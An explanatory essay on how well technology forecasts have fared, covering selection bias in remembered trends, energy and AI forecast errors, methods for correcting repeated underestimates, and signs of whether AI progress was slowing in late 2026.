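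American forecasters also overestimated total energy use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a comparison by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey, in which only one old forecast came close to actual US energy use. That forecast was meant to show that the country could run on renewable power, not to predict what would happen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the EIA's forecasts of world energy in 2000 were also generally too high for oil, gas and renewables including hydropower. Its forecasts for nuclear power were generally too low, although forecasters had once overestimated nuclear more than any other technology.

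Supersonic airliners and self-driving cars belong on this list. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, with a small fleet in Austin, Texas. Driverless taxis did arrive, so his error was about timing and scale, but it would have looked much worse in 2022.

### A hundred invented trends

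Suppose 100 trends have each beaten their forecasts for ten years, and over the next ten years 40 keep beating them and 60 stop. The true rate of continuation is 40%. If people remember half of the trends that continued but only a tenth of those that stopped, they will recall 20 that continued and six that stopped. The rate of continuation among the trends they recall is 77%.

The table keeps the six remembered trends that stopped and varies how memorable the others are.

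| Chance of remembering a continuing trend | Continuing trends remembered | Stopped trends remembered | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 100% | 40 | 6 | 87% |

If people remembered only the trends that continued, the apparent rate of continuation would be 100%, whatever the true rate was. Alexander's ranking has this bias, since only a trend that continued can enter it. Gathering more examples in the same way would not remove the bias, because it comes from how people find them.

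If we knew how much more likely people are to remember trends that continued, we could correct for it by division. In the 77% case, the apparent odds that a trend continued are 20 to 6, and people are five times as likely to remember a trend that continued as one that stopped, so the corrected odds are 4 to 6, or 40%. But nobody knows the real ratio for technology trends, and it may differ between audiences. Someone who wants to argue that AI will stall will remember Concorde and the Pentium 4, as in the first row of the table. Counting how many of the trends in solar, shale, clock speed, airliner speed and genome sequencing ended doesn't give a usable rate either, because all five are famous too.

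### The measure, the start date and the forecaster

A writer can also choose how to describe a trend after seeing how it turned out. Computing seems to have stalled around 2005 if measured by clock speed, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) finds that integrated circuits improved roughly exponentially for five decades. Both descriptions are accurate, but a writer who picks the one that suits their argument has not tested it.

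The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of quantity. On METR's chart of time horizons, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so the first tenfold jump was much easier than the second. They don't dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially, but equal distances on the chart don't represent equal gains in ability.

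Whether a trend counts as stopped can depend on a study's start and end dates. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) includes the height of the world's tallest structure, which grew from 1950 until 1963, stayed level for 46 years and then grew again. This would have counted as a stopped trend in a study ending in 2000, but as a trend with a long pause in one ending in 2020.

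Whether a technology beat its forecasts also depends on the forecaster. Solar capacity in 2025 was nearly double BloombergNEF's 2020 forecast but well below LUT's 2017 scenario. The IEA's forecasts are a reasonable choice because governments rely on them, but critics also keep citing them because their errors were so large.

### Checking 100 forecasts from 1967

A fairer approach is to score every forecast on an old list, as Richard Albright did in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). His list came from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and correct) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

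About 45% of the forecasts passed. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers among the best rated, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes this to falling costs, which make innovation cheaper and let more people contribute, sustaining the trends that forecasters rely on.

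Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that the 100 innovations on their first list were very likely. They gave odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (17–83%) for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the first 100 were more than 83% likely. But they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in their book. Muehlhauser adds that many items were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to say whether 45% is a good score.

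Albright's review also can't measure underprediction. Kahn and Wiener listed things that would happen by 2000, and a forecast of that kind can only be right or too optimistic. Widespread business computing counts as correct even if it spread much faster than they imagined, and an important invention they left off the list doesn't count at all. The 45% is good evidence that experts often expect too much, but it isn't comparable with the IEA's record on solar.

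In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay considers what someone in 1966 would have expected by projecting past progress forward. His answer, which rests only on his own judgement, is that they would have expected far too much in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and too little only in electronics. Kay suspects that this one sector misled people about how fast everything else was changing. If so, computing is unusual, and examples from it are weak evidence about technology in general. They may be better evidence about AI, which runs on computers, but computing trends can stall too, as clock speed did.

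Forecasts have scored higher in other evaluations. On his blog Hinesight, a professional futurist reports about 67% accuracy in his own exercise, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Albright's figure was much lower, probably in part because it came from outside judges, whereas forecasters who mark their own work can be generous with vague predictions. The lists also differ in difficulty, so the percentages can't be used to rank the forecasters.

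### Rates of improvement across many technologies

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues measured how fast technologies improve, whether or not anyone had forecast their progress. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covered 28 fields and found that an exponential curve fitted the history of each one well. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reported that the rates of improvement ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year and stayed roughly constant over time.

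For each field, the researchers chose a measure of what buyers want from the technology, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They collected values from different years and fitted an exponential to get the improvement rate. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) reports that the 28 fields account for a little over 10% of US patents. It also reports that fields whose patents other inventors cite often and soon tend to improve faster. The correlation was 0.76, so citations accounted for about 58% of the variation in improvement rates.

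Magee, Anuraag Singh and Giorgio Triulzi later used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields, which cover nearly every definable technology (*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, 2020). More than 60% of the fields improved by less than 12.5% a year, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), a US technology policy institute. The slowest field, mechanical skin treatment for hair and wrinkles, improved by 1.9% a year. Famous trends like clock speed and genome sequencing are much faster than the typical technology. Clock speed grew by 50% a year from 1997 to 2001, and genome sequencing gave about 54% more data per dollar each year even before its steep phase.

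This is the broadest evidence available on how fast technologies improve, and because it includes dull technologies it avoids the most obvious bias. But most of the 1,757 rates are estimates from patents rather than measurements, and the method leaves out inventions that nobody patented. It also contains no forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasts were too low. An exponential can fit several decades of data well even if progress stopped for some of them, so a single rate can hide a pause.

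AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for those flat stretches in 11 data series. It counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude more intense in 16 years, and then the record was not broken for 19 years. The land speed record had three plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years. Some of the plateaus fell during the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

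This seems to contradict Magee's steady exponentials, but the measures are different. Most of the AI Impacts series follow records, such as the fastest car or the highest crewed flight, which can stand for decades if nobody pays to beat them. Magee measured what ordinary buyers get, which companies always have a reason to improve. AI Impacts was also looking for examples of progress stopping, and it judged the plateaus by eye. It took many of its series from its earlier *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which had searched for suspected sudden jumps and favoured measures with available data. The 11 series show that long plateaus happen and that progress often resumes, but not what share of trends have such plateaus.

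Databases of technology costs are also selective. A test of extrapolation on 62 technologies used only sources with at least ten years of consistent data, according to MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. A technology that failed after four years would leave no such record. Such tests therefore mostly measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that survived.

### What a fair sample would require

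To find out how often trends keep beating their forecasts, a researcher would have to choose the trends before looking at the outcomes. One way is to take every technology covered by a set of publications in, say, 1990 and 2000, including those that companies later abandoned. Each forecast should keep its original measure, so that nobody can replace clock speed with transistor counts afterwards. The researcher would also need to define continuation, for example as exceeding the forecast again in the following ten years, and to find judges with no stake in the answer.

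The EIA's retrospective reviews come reasonably close to a fair sample of energy trends, because the agency scores its past forecasts for many fuels. The reviews include forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. But all of these errors concern only the US energy system, and some share a cause, such as the shale boom, which affected both gas and coal.

Even a small random sample would improve on memory. If the true rate of continuation is 40%, as in the invented example, a random sample of 25 independent trends would usually give an estimate between 20% and 60%. That would rule out the 77% that people got from the 26 trends they remembered. With 100 trends, the range narrows to about 30–50%. Estimates from real trends would be less precise, because technologies such as solar, wind and batteries respond to the same policies and could all beat their forecasts together.

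## Should past underestimates of AI lead forecasters to raise their forecasts?

Forecasters should raise an AI forecast if they have repeatedly underestimated the same quantity and haven't already corrected for it. Many have underestimated AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenue. But they have overestimated other things, and some have since raised their forecasts so much that raising them again could be a mistake.

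### Forecasts made before 2025

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. About seven years later, Alexander checked the experts' answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias, since their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different experts. When Alexander checked in 2023, nine milestones had come before their median dates and none had come after. That count exaggerates how much the experts underestimated AI, because every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. The size of the errors is better evidence. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so early, and three of the nine had already happened when Grace ran the survey.

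Some of these forecasts had moved in the wrong direction. In 2016 the experts correctly expected AI to write the history essay in 2023, but in 2022 they expected it in 2025. Over those six years, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Alexander suspects that people give a reasonable-sounding number of years regardless of when they are asked.

The direction of the errors also depends on what people are forecasting. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found no overall bias. Forecasts of scores on benchmarks (standard tests) were too low, while those of computing power and the number of research papers were too high.

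The largest errors came from a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on the tournament's topics. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
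|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General progress in language models contributed to all four of these surprises, so they are not independent. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was 10,000 tonnes. Raising all technology forecasts would have made that error worse.

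### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, a project called AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress over the year. The group expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Latest figure given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
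|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
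| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were fairly close, but the Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey materials also gave an outdated best Cybench score of 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the old figure may account for half of the miss.

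Old data explain less of the error in revenue. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have raised $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, still well below the actual figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even this group expected.

Later forecasts by a broader panel were further off. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon solved 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15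 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had been the furthest behind. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast was a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI systems reached 94% in September 2026. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, so raising their forecasts would have made them less accurate.

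### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. In it, AI takes over all coding and then becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

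In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both dates were later than the scenario's, but the gap doesn't show how much they had changed their minds, because the scenario described what they thought most likely, not their median forecast. They soon moved their estimates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected.

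Forecasters have also overreacted to a single surprise. FrontierMath scores jumped from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The revision overshot but still made the forecast more accurate.

### The case for correcting repeated errors

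People who want to raise AI forecasts argue that a long run of underestimates suggests something is wrong with the method, and that waiting for an explanation means repeating the error. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too low five times in a row, its owner can add two kilograms to the next reading without finding out what is wrong with it. The IEA's solar projections would have been more accurate for most of two decades if somebody had simply raised them.

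There is also a plausible reason for AI forecasts to be too low. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people naturally expect growth in a straight line. A quantity that doubles twice a year grows about a millionfold in ten years, and few people would guess a number that large. Todd found a related mistake in his own forecasts. He hadn't appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% could represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Such a habit would bias many forecasts in the same direction until the forecaster noticed it.

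The size of the correction should depend on how many independent errors the record contains, and many of the AI errors share a cause. If a forecaster thinks lasting bias and one-off surprises are typically about equal in size, a standard statistical rule is to correct for n/(n + 1) of the average past error, where n is the number of independent errors. The forecaster would correct for five-sixths of the average error if there were five independent errors, but only half if one surprise caused all five.

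### The risk of correcting just before a trend ends

Every trend eventually slows, and the case for raising forecasts to correct for past underestimates is most persuasive just before that happens, when the record of underestimates is longest. Forecasters would then apply a correction based on the fast years to the first slow one. The 2001 chip roadmap may have made this mistake with clock speeds, and BloombergNEF's early forecast for solar in 2026 was also much too high after years of underestimates.

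This risk is easy to see with benchmarks because no score can exceed 100%. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to about 90%, since scores on other benchmarks had usually risen quickly from a similar level. The best score at the end of the year was 81%.

It is hard to know when a trend is close to ending. In any year since 2002, the IEA could have left its solar projections alone on the grounds that the trend must end someday, and in almost every year that would have been a bad reason. A forecaster who refuses to correct a forecast for this reason is in effect predicting that the trend will end soon, and needs evidence for that.

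### The case for fixing the cause instead

People who prefer causal models say that if forecasters can work out why an AI forecast failed, the record of solar or clock speed matters little. The IEA's errors came partly from its assumptions about policy and interest rates, and there is no reason to expect that AI forecasters made the same mistakes. The famous precedents are also not a fair sample of technology trends.

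The best example of this approach is a re-examination of Bio Anchors, a forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, using reference points such as the human brain. She then estimated how quickly effective computation would grow, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Her forecast for human-level AI centred on the 2050s.

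Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input. She assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the gain at 200%. Her other inputs had smaller errors. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her forecast. When John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

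A general correction could not have done this, because someone who knew only that AI forecasts tended to be too low might have made Cotra's date two years earlier or twenty. The faulty input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, was also easy to identify in advance, and at least two readers of her report singled it out before the outcome was known. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithms, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. That paper used an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, so algorithms for it were advancing more slowly than those for the most capable AI systems.

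But human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows whether 2030 is a better forecast. Cotra's smaller errors also all made her date later, as we would expect if she were habitually cautious. A causal model contains many judgements, and a cautious person may lean towards a later date in each. A record of underprediction is therefore useful even to someone with a causal model, because it suggests which assumptions to check first.

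### How a correction works

Suppose a forecaster always assumes that next year's figure will equal the latest one, while the actual figure doubles every year. The forecasts for five years are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the results are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each forecast is half the result, and the uncorrected forecast for the sixth year is 160.

A full correction doubles that forecast to 320. A half correction on a logarithmic scale multiplies it by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, because multiplying by that twice doubles the forecast. The actual value in the sixth year is 320 if the trend continues and 160 if it stops.

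| Correction | Forecast | If the trend continues | If the trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | Too low by a factor of 2 | Correct |
| Half | 226 | Too low by a factor of 1.41 | Too high by a factor of 1.41 |
| Full | 320 | Correct | Too high by a factor of 2 |

The half correction is never exactly right, but it avoids the largest errors. The best correction depends on the chance p that the trend continues. A forecast that corrects for a share k of the past error will be too low by 1 − k doublings if the trend continues and too high by k doublings if it stops. The expected squared error is p(1 − k)² + (1 − p)k², which is smallest when k equals p. A forecaster who gives the trend a 70% chance of continuing should therefore make 70% of the correction, for a forecast of 160 × 2^0.7, or about 260.

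For forecasts one year ahead, correcting too late, when the trend is about to stop, does little harm. Suppose the trend continues for four more years and then stops. A forecaster who never corrects is too low by a factor of two in each of those four years. One who corrects fully is too high by a factor of two once, and then sees that the trend has stopped.

Raising a long-range forecast is much riskier than raising a short-range one. Assuming a doubling in each of the next five years multiplies the forecast by 32. If the trend stops immediately, that forecast will be 32 times too high, and even half the correction, measured on a log scale, would make it 5.7 times too high. The argument that trends end is therefore a good reason to be cautious about raising forecasts for 2031, but a weak reason not to raise next year's.

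### Moving the forecast or widening the range

Errors in one direction are a reason to move the central forecast, while errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range around it. In the invented example, a forecaster who keeps 160 as the central forecast and widens the range equally in both directions on a logarithmic scale needs a range of 80 to 320 to include continued doubling. That range also allows for the figure to fall by half, which nothing in the record suggests. Moving the central forecast to 226 allows a narrower range of 160 to 320, which includes both the original forecast and continued doubling.

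Bio Anchors now looks too late in its central date and too narrow in its range. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised it for using single numbers instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress.

The 2025 survey gives less reason to widen ranges in general. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average across the seven questions with numerical answers was about 77%, close to the 80% target. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

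### Have forecasters already adjusted?

If forecasters have already corrected for past underestimates, a reader who raises their forecasts again counts the same evidence twice. In the invented example, a forecaster who has learned from the record predicts 320. A reader who knows only that the forecaster's past predictions were too low might double that to 640, which would be twice the actual value if the trend continues and four times the actual value if it stops.

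Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his main mistakes, which included expecting progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. His later forecasts were more accurate. He now suspects that his median revenue forecast, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, is too high. Raising it because his early 2025 forecasts were too low would correct a second time for mistakes he seems to have fixed already.

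Other forecasters adjusted too little. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits her forecast of the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. The increase was only about a quarter of a doubling, and within weeks she thought the forecast was too low.

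The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has only partly adjusted its forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs about twice as much as experts did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median expert expected the time horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, would produce almost exactly the same increase. Before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of about 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

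The panel's longer-range forecast was much more cautious. The median expert didn't expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030, although a doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach it around September 2027. The two medians imply that the time horizon would take nearly three years to double after 2026. The IEA's old solar projections levelled off in a similar way. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which is closer to the trend.

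Comparing a forecast with an extrapolation of the trend shows whether the forecast already assumes that the trend will continue. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 did assume this, at the older, slower rate, but their forecast for 2030 assumed a sharp slowdown. A reader who sees no reason for that slowdown could reasonably move the eight-hour date earlier. A date of 2027 would already assume that the trend continues in full, so an even earlier date would require evidence that the faster pace since 2024 will last.

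## Which of these warning signs are visible in AI in 2026?

Test results show no sign that AI progress was slowing in November 2026. The clearest warning signs concern what that progress depends on. Most new AI computing capacity has gone to one country, and AI companies have paused some of their own work over safety concerns.

The warning signs also depend on the trend. Computing capacity, spending, test scores, time horizons and everyday use are all growing, but any of them could stop, as clock speed did, while the others continue. The table shows the state of each trend in late November.

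| Warning sign | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visible bend in the data | Absent in test scores, present in computing capacity | Record scores, but capacity is growing less quickly than in 2023 |
| Side costs rising faster than benefits | Unmeasurable | Nobody can put a reliable value on much of the work |
| Users no longer gaining from more | Present for some tasks | Some work can't justify the price of the best models |
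| Dependence on few actors | Present | The United States has received 72% of computing capacity since 2022 |
| Public and regulatory limits | Present, but brief so far | Companies have paused training and then resumed releases |
| Insiders expecting a stop | Mostly absent | Most of their warnings are about progress becoming too fast |
| Calculable limit with a date | Absent | Costs can't grow at this rate forever, but no calculation gives a year |

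### Are test scores slowing down?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A steady rise in points means exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

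Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the record had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have been about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was more than five months ahead of that pace. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. The scores also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, but Epoch's November figure was 169, a difference of more than half of Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra.

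A slowdown could take months to notice. Epoch's 90% range for a leading model typically extends about three points on either side of its score. If growth halved to 7 points a year, the record would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months. One field could also level off while the combined index kept rising. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

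Time horizons show no slowdown either. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so in November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, month-long tasks are about seven months away. The newsletter Understanding AI expected them in 2028, assuming a doubling every six or seven months.

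Changing the tasks used to measure progress can change the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. A slowdown in progress around the time of such a revision would be hard to detect.

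### What happens when a test reaches its ceiling?

Test scores can nearly stop rising while AI systems keep improving. If a model goes from solving 50 of 100 tasks to solving 67, its odds of solving a task double, from 1:1 to about 2:1. Going from 98 to 99 also roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1, but adds only one point to the score.

Time horizons have a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails to measure it. If the model completes almost every task in the test set, METR can't tell whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 200.

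METR (2026) ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, but now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Others used several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

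According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed using a measure with no maximum score, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Better prediction doesn't translate directly into more useful work, so perplexity could keep improving after users had stopped noticing the gains.

### How large is the gap between tests and real work?

Naam argues that the famous charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied.

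OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more encouraging account of the company's agents. The table shows how often they completed research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both accounts can be right. Suppose that in any given month, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. If we also take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This estimate is rough, because it uses only two success rates for each month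 and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

Naam has good evidence of a large gap, but weaker evidence that progress is ending. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents are improving almost as quickly as METR's trend implies, though from a much lower starting point. Seven months of data is too little to tell whether their figure at an 80% success rate ever grew faster than it does now.

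The gap may come partly from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR tried to test such work by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the current training method can't teach this kind of judgement, progress on research could slow while coding scores keep rising.

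### Do insiders expect progress to stop?

Many insiders are more worried that progress will speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors forecast and now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". According to the article, even most people who fear such outcomes think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

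The most influential new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considers that number very uncertain.

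This matters because several older trends continued only when a new source of growth was ready in time. If AI is already doing useful research, it could be that source when computing capacity grows more slowly. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also acknowledges that its measure covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

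Outside researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Naam adds that Anthropic's public results improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with its rivals.

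### Are costs rising faster than benefits?

The data on computing capacity show a slowdown. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the apparent change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Some chips also run finished models much more efficiently than their raw speed suggests, so raw speed understates their improvement.

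Growth of 2.5-fold a year puts pressure on budgets and power grids even if chips keep improving. If each unit of computing power cost 30% less and used 30% less electricity every year, adding 2.5 times as much as the year before would still take 75% more money and electricity. Data centres need processors, memory chips and power, so a shortage of any one could limit the total. So far, AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make the spending plausible.

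Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price users pay for a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. The cost of using the best models is harder to judge. OpenAI claims that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting, and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

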